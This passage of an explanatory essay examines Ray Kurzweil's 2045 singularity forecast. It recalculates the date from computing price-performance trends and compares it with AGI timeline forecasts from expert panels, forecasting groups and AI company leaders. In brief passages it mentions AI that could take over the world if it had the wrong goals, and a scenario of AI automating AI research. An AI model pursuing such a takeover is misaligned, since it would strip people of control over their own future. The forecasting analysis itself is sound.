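# Will the singularity arrive by 2045? Why forecasts disagree, and how delays in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would move the date

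## What is predicted for 2045, and the three technologies behind it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology, above all artificial intelligence, changes so fast that life afterwards hardly resembles life before. Authors have used the word for several different events. The best-known date for any of them is 2045, predicted by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who has kept to that year since 2005. He developed early machines that read printed text aloud and later worked on language technology at Google. Kurzweil expects three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), to bring about the singularity.

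### What the word means

The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it describes points such as x = 0 in the function y = 1/x. As x shrinks towards zero, y grows past every finite limit, and at zero the function has no value. Physicists borrowed the term for the centre of a black hole. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly applied it to history, where ever-faster technical progress seemed to him to be heading for a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Kurzweil (2005) retells this history in *The Singularity Is Near* and quotes I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, two later writers who gave the idea most of its content.

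The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His argument requires only a machine that is good enough at designing machines. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on whether each improvement is easier or harder to make than the last, and people still disagree about that.

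Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, presented his version in 1993 at a symposium that NASA organised. He argued that once minds greater than human ones drive progress, it will speed up, including progress in making still greater minds. He compared this with the step from animals to people. Natural selection tests adaptations in the world over generations, while people run "what ifs" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a similar step beyond people would throw out all the previous rules. Readers took from this the idea of a horizon, the arrival of such minds, beyond which forecasters cannot see. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, later described it plainly as a point after which "mere humans can't predict what happens next". Vinge himself expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030.

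Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with computers until the machine part of their thinking far outweighs the biological part, and the distinction between person and machine means little. Like Vinge, he describes the singularity as a horizon that is hard to see past, but he thinks people can still make meaningful statements about life beyond it. He also insists that nothing becomes infinite. An exponential curve, unlike 1/x, has a finite value at every point, so no point on the curve is a singularity by itself. Kurzweil got to 2045 roughly by choosing a level of computing power that would count as one and finding the year in which the curve crosses it.

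So 2045 is Kurzweil's date for the merger. Good's intelligence explosion could happen in 2030 without bringing about that merger, because an AI can improve itself in a data centre without being connected to anyone's brain. Speakers often switch between these meanings of "singularity". In June 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that people would look back in ten years and realise they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity". At that point he was discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). A listener who had just read Kurzweil could easily mistake the remark for support for the 2045 date.

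### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Kurzweil summarized the three revolutions in an essay he adapted from his book for the magazine *The Futurist*. Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny* introduced the essay in the March–April 2006 issue, which also carried comments from invited writers, including Hall.

Kurzweil uses "genetics" to mean treating biology as information that people can edit. Drug discovery had long been a search for substances that happened to work, and he expected researchers to design treatments instead. RNA interference, for instance, switches a gene off by destroying the messenger molecule that carries its instructions. Gene therapy adds new genetic information or suppresses what is there. Kurzweil cited an estimate by the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas that eliminating half of all medically preventable conditions would raise life expectancy to 150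 years. Even so, he thought biological methods would have a limited effect, and that real longevity would come only when people left their biological bodies behind.

The essay uses "nanotechnology" in two senses, and anyone checking the forecast has to know which one is meant. Kurzweil applied the word to any technology whose key features measure less than 100 nanometres, a nanometre being a billionth of a metre. By that definition, nanotechnology already existed in 2006. Chips had features smaller than 100 nanometres, and researchers were using nanoparticles to tag proteins in diagnostic tests and to carry drugs to particular places in the body. Kurzweil also used the word for molecular manufacturing, in which machines build objects by placing atoms or molecules under programmed control. Nobody had yet built structures that could assemble others like themselves, a step Kurzweil called essential.

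His larger promises are almost any product on demand, rebuilt bodies, and billions of nanobots (hypothetical microscopic robots with nanoscale parts) travelling through the bloodstream. All of these need molecular manufacturing. As evidence, he cited a trend in which engineers shrink the key features of their devices by a factor of more than four per linear dimension every decade. That trend comes mostly from chipmaking and similar crafts, and making transistors smaller does not give engineers a machine that places atoms.

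The label "robotics" is also misleading. Kurzweil wrote that he was referring to artificial intelligence in all its variations, not "exclusively—or even primarily—to humanoid-looking droids." He also called it strong AI, meaning computer thinking that exceeds human thinking, and considered it the most profound of the three revolutions. In his 2005 book, he predicted that supercomputers would have enough power to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and personal computers by about 2020. Software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge conversing by text could not tell it from a person.

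Much of the software was to come from studying the brain. In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil explained that engineers would learn the brain's methods and add them to the toolkit for building AI, rather than simply copy a brain into a supercomputer. Once a machine matched people, it would soon surpass them, because machines can share a skill at electronic speed, while people have to teach it through language.

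The revolutions also advance one another, and Kurzweil treated whether nanotechnology or strong AI would come first as a chicken-and-egg question. Strong AI could solve any remaining design problems in molecular manufacturing. Or molecular manufacturing could come first, supply the hardware for strong AI, and provide nanobots to scan living brains in enough detail to show how they work. He expected nanotechnology to come first by a few years, with its most important breakthroughs around 2025 and strong AI in 2029.

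Two commentators in Tucker's feature disagreed with parts of this. Hall expected AI well before nanotechnology made neuron-level brain scans possible, and thought the missing software breakthroughs could easily come within a decade. John Smart, who led the Acceleration Studies Foundation, thought Kurzweil was too optimistic about biology, which Smart considered too frail, slow and complex to take people past their natural limits in any reasonable time. If both were right, AI would arrive first, and further progress in genetics and nanotechnology would depend on how much AI could advance them.

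Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, took the forecast seriously but did not welcome it. In Wired magazine in 2000, he warned that the same three technologies could let small groups cause mass destruction, because engineered organisms and machines might copy themselves. He urged researchers to give up some lines of work. Kurzweil accepted a narrower restriction, a ban on physical devices that can replicate in the wild outside human control.

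### The dated milestones, and which of them have moved

Kurzweil put years on most of these steps, which makes his forecasts easier to check than most futurists', and he has revisited them publicly several times since. He kept both headline dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the Turing test by 2029 and the singularity around 2045. In a June 2024 interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, the host asked whether the singularity might come before 2045, and Kurzweil said he was sticking with that date. In March 2025 he told an audience in Barcelona that 2045 was "a conservative estimate", according to a transcript in the collection *Ray Kurzweil* (2025). He gave the year again in an October 2025 lecture at MIT, reported in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*.

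| Milestone | Date given in 2005–2006 | Date given since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Society feels the full effects of the genetics revolution | by 2020 | biotech cures diseases and extends healthy life over "the coming decade" |
| Medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy per calendar year | none in the Futurist essay | 2029 to 2035; more recently, about 2032 |
| Effects of nanotechnology are widespread and obvious | mid to late 2020s, a decade behind genetics | nanotechnology matures in the 2030s |
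| Nanobots link brains to computers | around 2030 | in the 2030s |
| AI reaches human level | 2029 | 2029, probably sooner |
| Singularity | 2045 ("mid-2040s" in the essay) | 2045 |

Kurzweil's dates for AI and the singularity have not changed. The dates in between, for biology and nanotechnology, are now later, some by a few years and the genetics date by more than a decade. Under the 2006 schedule, brain nanobots had about fifteen years to spread and improve before the singularity. If they arrive in the late 2030s, they will have perhaps seven. Either the original schedule had a lot of slack, or Kurzweil derived 2045 from the curve for computing power alone, not from these milestones.

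Kurzweil's description of the singularity has also narrowed. In 2006 he described it as a period when the pace of change would irreversibly alter human existence, and all three revolutions led up to it. In 2024 he described it as the moment when nanotechnology lets people expand their brains "with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", giving them millions of times the computing power that biology did. The 2024 version is easier to test, and it depends far more on a single device that does not exist.

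In October 2024, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked Kurzweil why the singularity would take until 2045 if AI matches every human expert by 2029, sixteen years earlier, and keeps doubling in power. Kurzweil replied that AI of that kind amplifies people but still feels like somebody else, and that the singularity requires it to become part of them. Brain implants had by then let two paralysed patients control a computer. He expected nanobots to provide far more capable links in the 2030s, and intelligence to increase a millionfold by 2045. Diamandis then asked whether self-improving AI would cause a sudden explosion. Kurzweil said no, and that he expected very fast, exponential growth without a single sudden jump.

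That answer leaves 2045 open to objections that it is too late and that it is too early. People who believe in Good's intelligence explosion see no reason for such a long gap after human-level AI, while anyone who doubts that nanobots will ever travel through the brain's capillaries has no reason to expect Kurzweil's event by 2045, or at all.

TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, an unsigned summary of another conversation with Diamandis, quotes Kurzweil as expecting to reach his "definition of singularity" within ten years, with everyone at least a thousand times more intelligent. That is earlier than his usual date of 2045, but the summary also gives 2045, so the remark is weak evidence that he has changed his mind. Both dates could also fit on one curve. Ten yearly doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million, so a thousandfold gain in the mid-2030s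 would lead to a millionfold gain around 2045. But if a thousandfold gain already counts as the singularity, the threshold is less precise than a single year suggests.

### Median dates and 80% intervals

Other forecasters tend to give probabilities. People often compare these forecasts by their median dates and 80% intervals. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Her median date is 2040, when she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Her 80% interval runs from the 10% point in 2030 to the 90% point in 2075. It extends ten years before the median and thirty-five years after it. This lopsidedness is common in technology forecasts because an event can't happen before today but can be delayed for a very long time. The last 10% includes the possibility that it never happens.

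Kurzweil gives a year without an uncertainty range, so we can't tell how surprised he would be if the singularity arrived in 2060. If he literally meant "conservative" when he described the date that way in 2025, his median estimate is earlier than 2045, and 2045 is closer to a year by which he is fairly confident it will have happened.

To judge the 2045 date, we first need to redo the calculation behind it with current figures. We can then compare it with other forecasts, after establishing which event each forecaster is predicting, and check how accurate people who make such forecasts have been. Genetics, nanotechnology and AI each need a separate estimate of how late they are running. Because AI may shorten the delays in the other two, we have to consider these estimates together before we can work out how far one late technology moves the overall date, and how to plan around a date that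 stays uncertain.

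## Recalculating the year 2045

Kurzweil calculated the 2045 date in a few paragraphs of his 2005 book, under the heading "Setting a Date for the Singularity". The calculation is simple enough to redo by hand, and it gives the year in which newly built computers would have a billion times the processing power of all human brains combined.

### The inputs

Kurzweil estimated the brain's processing power, in calculations per second (cps), by scaling up from small regions whose work engineers had already reproduced on computers. For example, the roboticist Hans Moravec had studied a patch of the retina containing 0.02 grams of neurons, which detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. A computer needs about a hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the patch takes a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much, so matching all of it would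 take roughly 10¹⁴ cps (a hundred trillion). A model of how people locate sounds also gave an estimate of 10¹⁴ cps, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum gave 10¹⁵. Kurzweil raised the figure to 10¹⁶ to be conservative. Copying a particular person's mind, neuron by neuron, might take 10¹⁹ cps.

Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) each total 10²⁶ cps. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s, when the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on it. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would supply 10³⁵ cps, a billion times the human total. He considered this change profound enough to call the singularity. By the same arithmetic, machines built in the early 2030s would match all human brains, but he rejected that date because intelligence would not yet have expanded enough.

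The research group AI Impacts reconstructed Kurzweil's argument step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and found no reason for requiring machines a billion times as powerful as all of humanity. Machines equal to all of humanity might already be disruptive, in which case a billion is only an upper bound. AI Impacts also noticed that Kurzweil compares one year's new machines with all living brains, when he should include older machines that still run. Including them would bring the date forward by only about six months if output doubles every nine months, because all the machines ever built would then have about 1.7 times the power of the latest year's.

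The choice of a billion matters more. Elsewhere in the same book, Kurzweil describes the singularity as an expansion of human intelligence by "a factor of trillions", while in the publisher's summary of his 2024 sequel the gain is millionfold. These figures don't all measure the same thing, but a million and a trillion are about twenty doublings apart, and the date stayed at 2045 throughout. *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006), a reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly's criticism of the book's arguments from exponential growth, returned to Kurzweil's comparison with a horizon. He offered no way to calculate where on the curve that horizon lies, so the billion remains a judgement.

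### How the date responds to each input

For anything that doubles at a steady pace:

date = start year + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level)

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) around 2020. Reaching 10²⁶ cps by 2045 would take a ten-billionfold increase, or log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33.2 doublings, which is one every nine months. Doubling every year would move the date to 2053, and doubling every two years, the pace people usually associate with Moore's law (the trend in the number of transistors on a chip), would move it to about 2086.

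A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so if the brain needs ten times more computing than Kurzweil assumed, the date slips by two and a half years at his pace and more than six at the slower one. Kurzweil argued that precision hardly matters here, because an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the singularity by only about eight years, and one a million times too low by about fifteen. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year, but he subtracted two years because he expected the doublings to speed up. With two-year doublings, the same error would delay the singularity by twenty years. An error that large is plausible, since his own figure for simulating neurons in detail is a thousand times his working figure.

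The book also gives several dates for the same milestones. Kurzweil predicts that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second (cps) by the mid-2040s in one passage, by 2050 in another and around 2049 in the appendix. For 10¹⁶ cps, he gives 2025 on ordinary processors and 2023 in the appendix. He moves this date up to 2020 by including specialised chips and idle computers borrowed over the internet. These discrepancies amount to about five years. Most of the argument has to be about the doubling time, which can move the date by half a century.

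### The law of accelerating returns

A doubling time of nine months was shorter than any Kurzweil had observed. In 2005 he put the current doubling time at about a year, and he expected it to keep shrinking. He based this expectation on his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which argues that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage supplies better tools for building the next. For example, engineers use current computers to design new ones.

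Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, compares individual projects, which may fail, with molecules in a gas. Nobody can predict one molecule's path, but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well. When one kind of machinery reaches its limits, another takes over, as when electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

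The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts this into equations. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. He then lets the resources that people devote to computing, N, grow exponentially as well. Knowledge now grows at the rate c₂NV, so the growth rate itself keeps rising and the doubling time keeps falling. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. His fit to twentieth-century machines, with S as the cps that $1,000 buys, is:

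log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

On this curve, the doubling time falls from about fourteen months in 2005 to ten or eleven months in 2026 and eight months in 2049.

The whole calculation depends on the assumption that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. If advances instead get harder in proportion to what engineers already know, so that dW/dt = c₂V/W, knowledge grows linearly, and exponentially growing budgets only restore ordinary exponential growth. Both versions seem reasonable in theory, so choosing between them requires looking at prices.

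### What computing has actually cost

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, tracked 24 AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 in *Chip performance per dollar*. After inflation, the average dollar bought 49% more performance each year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% range 1.4 to 2.3 years). The group's dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), showed the same rate in November 2026. The record covers only three years, and growth was uneven. Price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

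The double exponential requires the doubling time to shrink steadily, but in longer records, too, it has gone up and down. AI Impacts describes a series in which performance per dollar rose by 14.2 factors of ten in 74 years, or one doubling every 1.6 years. From 2000 to 2014 the same series doubled about every 1.2 years, so Kurzweil was right in 2005 that the pace had picked up. Other data show that the faster pace did not last. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, found a doubling time of about 2.5 years, or 2.1 for the models that machine-learning researchers used. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found a doubling time of 3.7 years in data that ended in early 2017.

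The level of computing power per dollar is also behind schedule. At the end of 2025 a dollar bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, a measure that multiplies each operation by the number of bits in the figures it handles. For the 16-bit figures common in AI work, this is roughly 9 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* gives between 6 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for Nvidia's H100 chip, depending on the number format. Kurzweil expected 10¹⁶ by 2020, so five years after his date hardware had reached only about a hundredth of that level. His fitted curve passes the end-of-2025 level in 2016, so hardware is nine or ten years late, and the delay grows as long as computing power per dollar takes longer to double than it does on his curve.

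How to count a "calculation" is debatable. Eight-bit figures would double the total and 32-bit figures would halve it, but a factor of two is far smaller than the shortfall. The prices also cover only the chips. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that such figures omit electricity, cooling and buildings.

| Doubling time | Year $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps, starting from Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ in 2020 | Same, starting from 9 × 10¹³ at the end of 2025 | Delay if the brain needs ten times more |
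|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2045 | 2056 | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 2053 | 2066 | 3.3 years |
| 1.7 years (measured 2023–2025) | 2076 | 2094 | 5.6 years |
| 2 years | 2086 | 2106 | 6.6 years |
| 2.5 years (measured 2006–2021) | 2103 | 2126 | 8.3 years |

Price-performance would reach 10²⁶ in 2094 if it grew from the level Epoch AI measured at the pace Epoch AI measured. Uncertainty in the pace alone gives a range of about 2082 to 2118. To reach 10²⁶ by 2045, price-performance would have to double every six months from now on.

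Spending ten trillion dollars a year worldwide instead of one trillion would bring the date forward by only five to six years at the measured pace. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, but much of that growth comes from bigger budgets, which can't keep growing by two thirds a year for decades.

### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

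One objection to this calculation is that AI has become cheaper much faster than chips have. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and finds that it fell closer to tenfold a year than a thousandfold. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.5, and the rest comes from better algorithms, smaller models and competition between sellers. Using tenfold a year in the formula changes the date to 2038.

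That, however, confuses the price of a test score with the price of a calculation, and the target of 10²⁶ is a number of calculations. Better algorithms belong in the estimate of how much computing power it takes to match a brain. If programmers can do it with 10¹⁴ cps instead of 10¹⁶, the target falls by a factor of a hundred and the date comes forward by about eleven years at the measured pace. Moving the date from 2094 to 2045 would take a nearly half-billion-fold improvement, so that about 20 million cps matched a human brain. By Moravec's figures, AI programs already had more computing power than that in 1994. Perhaps intelligence can run on so little, but the price data come nowhere near showing it.

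Kurzweil wrote that his forecast did not rely on further gains in software efficiency, because hardware would keep accelerating. Instead, hardware has fallen behind his curve, and software has made up much of the difference. This weakens the case for 2045 far more than the case for human-level AI by 2029. A single machine that matches a person can run in an expensive data centre, even if $1,000 can't yet buy computing power equivalent to all of humanity's.

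### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who turned to business forecasting, is a critic of Kurzweil's forecast but also supplied some of the evidence for it. To avoid relying on his own selection, Modis had gathered thirteen lists of major events in the history of life and technology from sources such as Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Kurzweil used them to show that such events come ever closer together. In 2005 a forecasting journal asked Modis and four fellow members of its editorial board to review Kurzweil's book, and Modis has argued against its conclusion since.

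He objects that real growth follows an S-curve. The growth rate of a quantity x on such a curve is r(1 − x/M), where r is the full exponential rate and M is the ceiling. When x reaches 1% of the ceiling, it is still growing at 99% of the full exponential rate. At that point, a forecaster can hardly tell from the data whether there is a ceiling a hundred times higher or no ceiling at all.

Kurzweil accepts that each kind of machinery follows an S-curve, but argues that the next kind then takes over. He also accepts an overall limit, but calculates that physics would allow a one-kilogram computer to reach some 10⁴² cps without producing much heat. That is far more than the 2045 date requires, though such a computer might be too expensive to build. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, agrees that S-curves follow one another but argues that slow periods separate them, and he expected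 no runaway exponential trends up to the middle of the century. The price data support him on the slow periods, but they show no ceiling yet, because growth has picked up again after each one.

Modis has also tried to test the milestones directly. An exponential trend in his data implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he reports in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none appeared. His S-curve puts the next at around 2033, possibly a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. This is weak evidence because what counts as a milestone is a matter of judgment. Anyone who counts smartphones or large language models will find milestones that Modis did not. The same subjectivity undermines Kurzweil's original graph, since people who compile such lists remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones.

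Modis's *The Singularity Myth* criticizes Kurzweil for not estimating his uncertainties, and this criticism is harder to answer. Varying just one growth rate over a modest range spreads the recalculated date over 36 years.

### The complexity brake

In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that fast hardware is useless without software to match, and that writing software for human-level intelligence requires a scientific understanding of how minds work. They argued that this understanding does not reliably accelerate. The more researchers learn about a system as intricate as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step, and progress slows. They called this the "complexity brake". In the equations above, it corresponds to dW/dt = c₂V/W.

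Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, drawing on an argument from his book. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetitive, and Kurzweil estimates that it would compress to 30 to 100 million bytes. The brain's design has to fit within that. A mature brain contains about a billion times more information, which comes from repeating simple patterns and learning from experience. The basic wiring of the cerebellum, for instance, appears once in the genome and billions of times in the tissue. He compares this with the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed image generated by the formula Z = Z² + C.

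The comparison shows that a complicated thing can have a short description, but not that the description is easy to find. Someone who had only the picture might study it for years without guessing the formula. The genome is also short partly because cells already have the machinery to read it, and Kurzweil's byte count leaves out most of the chemistry that turns genes into a brain. His evidence for the speed of understanding was that brain-scanning resolution and databases were doubling every year. AI Impacts considers this speed the main point of disagreement with critics such as Allen, and thinks settling it would take better measures of progress in neuroscience.

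AI developers have largely bypassed this dispute by training systems on enormous quantities of text to write, reason and program, without waiting for a theory of the brain. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong that AI needed such a theory, and Kurzweil was wrong that its methods would come from studying the brain. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake may still apply to work on the brain and body, because engineers cannot choose an easier system to study there.

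### No term for genetics or nanotechnology

Written out in full, the quantity that Kurzweil calculated is:

(cps per $1,000 × yearly spending ÷ $1,000) ÷ (cps per brain × number of people)

He set the date at the point where this reaches a billion. None of the four inputs concerns gene therapy, ageing or links between brains and computers, so genetics could run fifty years late and the formula would still give 2045. Factories could also produce 10³⁵ cps of computing power that year without anyone having nanobots in their brain, and the merger that Kurzweil now means by the singularity would not have happened. The formula estimates when computing power will reach a certain level, and he treats that as the date of the merger.

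Nanotechnology does affect the date indirectly, through the doubling time. Kurzweil knew that flat silicon chips would reach their limits, and he relied on three-dimensional molecular computing to continue the curve, using circuits that assemble themselves in chemistry flasks instead of being made in giant factories. The chips in Epoch AI's data are still silicon made in giant factories. The slower doubling time may therefore already include some of the delay in nanotechnology, in which case a forecaster who starts from 2094 and adds a separate delay for molecular circuits would count that part twice.

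## Comparing forecasts that date different events

Kurzweil dates the merger to 2045, but the other forecasters in this comparison date different events. Some predict when AI will be able to do AI research, some when it will be able to do all office work, and some when it will transform the world. Two forecasters whose dates are twenty years apart may therefore disagree about very little.

### Who predicts what

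The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon surpass people at every kind of thinking. The group forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is the equivalent point for research staff. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

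According to figures that readers quoted in comments to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had a median date of November 2028 for TED-AI in August 2026 and gave it a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the dates earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

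The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a much larger group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. A system counts as AGI if it is commercially available and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047.

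In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. As an example of a later forecast, Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, who dates the full automation of remote work to 2045. Kurzweil gives the same year for the singularity, which is a different event.

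Leaders of AI companies tend to name earlier years. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November his Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg. Legg uses that term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can.

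| Forecaster | Event | Median or stated date | Spread | Date of statement | Physical work required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | People merge with AI | 2045 | none given | October 2025 | Yes, inside the brain |
| Kurzweil | AI reaches human level | 2029 | none given | 2024 | No |
| Kokotajlo | TED-AI | November 2028 | 23% by end of 2027 | August 2026 | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | not given here | November 2026 | No |
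| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | varies by author | November 2026 | No |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 (80% likely) | middle half 2039–2065 | April–May 2026 | No |
| LEAP superforecasters | Same | 2047, if before 2100 (80% likely) | not given | April–May 2026 | No |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead | early 2026 | Indirectly |
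| Erdil | All remote work automated | 2045 | not given | about 2025 | No |
| Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | about 2028–2029 | two to three years ahead | October 2026 | No |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | not given | November 2026 | No |

Most of these definitions leave out physical work. An AI could meet LEAP's standard even if no robot could fix a sink. Ord's definition doesn't mention robots either, but technology can hardly advance twice as fast unless people or machines build and test it. Only Kurzweil's 2045 event requires a device in the brain.

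These forecasts are easier to compare if each is converted into a chance that its event will have happened by 2045. The figures Ord reports for Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast imply a chance between 76% and 90%. Ord's median and interval imply about 60%, and Erdil's forecast gives 50% because its median date is 2045. For the LEAP experts, interpolating between the quartiles gives 39% if AGI arrives this century, and multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives 31%. None of these is the chance of a merger, which must be less likely than advanced AI alone if it also needs working nanobots.

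### Every task and every occupation

The clearest evidence that forecast dates depend on how the event is defined comes from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, later published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2116.

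An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later, so the gap can't be a forecast of how long the technology will take. Perhaps the word "occupation" made respondents think of surgeons and plumbers, whose jobs require trust and dexterity, while "task" suggested something closer to a benchmark.

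AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points to another large effect in the same survey. Researchers' forecasts differed depending on whether they gave the probability of a milestone by a fixed year or the year in which it would reach a fixed probability. Both answers describe the same probability curve, so a person with a settled forecast should give consistent answers. Many respondents probably didn't have one.

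The 2023 survey is now out of date. Forethought notes that researchers' timelines had already shortened by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. LEAP is newer, but its later date (2050, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey) doesn't show that experts have become more cautious. LEAP has different respondents and leaves out physical work, and its definition includes a cost limit and a condition about what the panel will agree on.

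Answers to another LEAP question show how demanding that definition is. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, or 35% in total, but their AGI answers imply only about a 22% chance of AGI by the same year. Part of the difference may come from comparing averages with medians. But experts could also consistently believe that AI could matter as much as farming did before it meets LEAP's standard, since one hard-to-automate occupation would be enough to delay AGI as defined.

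### What the LEAP date leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the result as a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050". Taken alone, that sounds like even odds by 2050. But 2050 is the median only for futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts gave those futures 80%. Treating the panel's median answers as if they came from one person, the overall chances are:

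- 20% by 2039
- 40% by 2050
- 60% by 2065
- 80% by 2100

The curve crosses 50% in about 2057, seven years after the headline date. It doesn't reach 90% this century, so the 80% interval has no upper end before 2100.

The panel also had to forecast its own opinion. If a system met every condition in 2040 but half the panel argued for five years that it didn't count, the correct answer to LEAP's question would be 2045. Such a dispute is plausible, since Ord mentions, and disagrees with, a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued current AI already qualified as AGI. The panel could also declare AGI too early, if most members accepted a system that fell short in a few occupations. The organisers can check agreement by polling, but the answer mixes a forecast of technology with a forecast of how experts will vote.

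The definition varies even within the announcement. Its main text compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote describes AGI as exceeding top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone who quotes the date with the footnote's definition will tie it to a higher standard of skill than the main text uses.

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had already been making that assumption, but the group had not been clear about it. A treaty, a new law or a voluntary pause would make the real date later without making the forecast wrong. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Kokotajlo, his team gives a 5–20% chance to something like its proposed agreement between the US and China, under which superintelligence would arrive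 in 2040. LEAP's question doesn't assume the fastest feasible development, so some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may come from expectations about politics.

### Three dates from one forecaster

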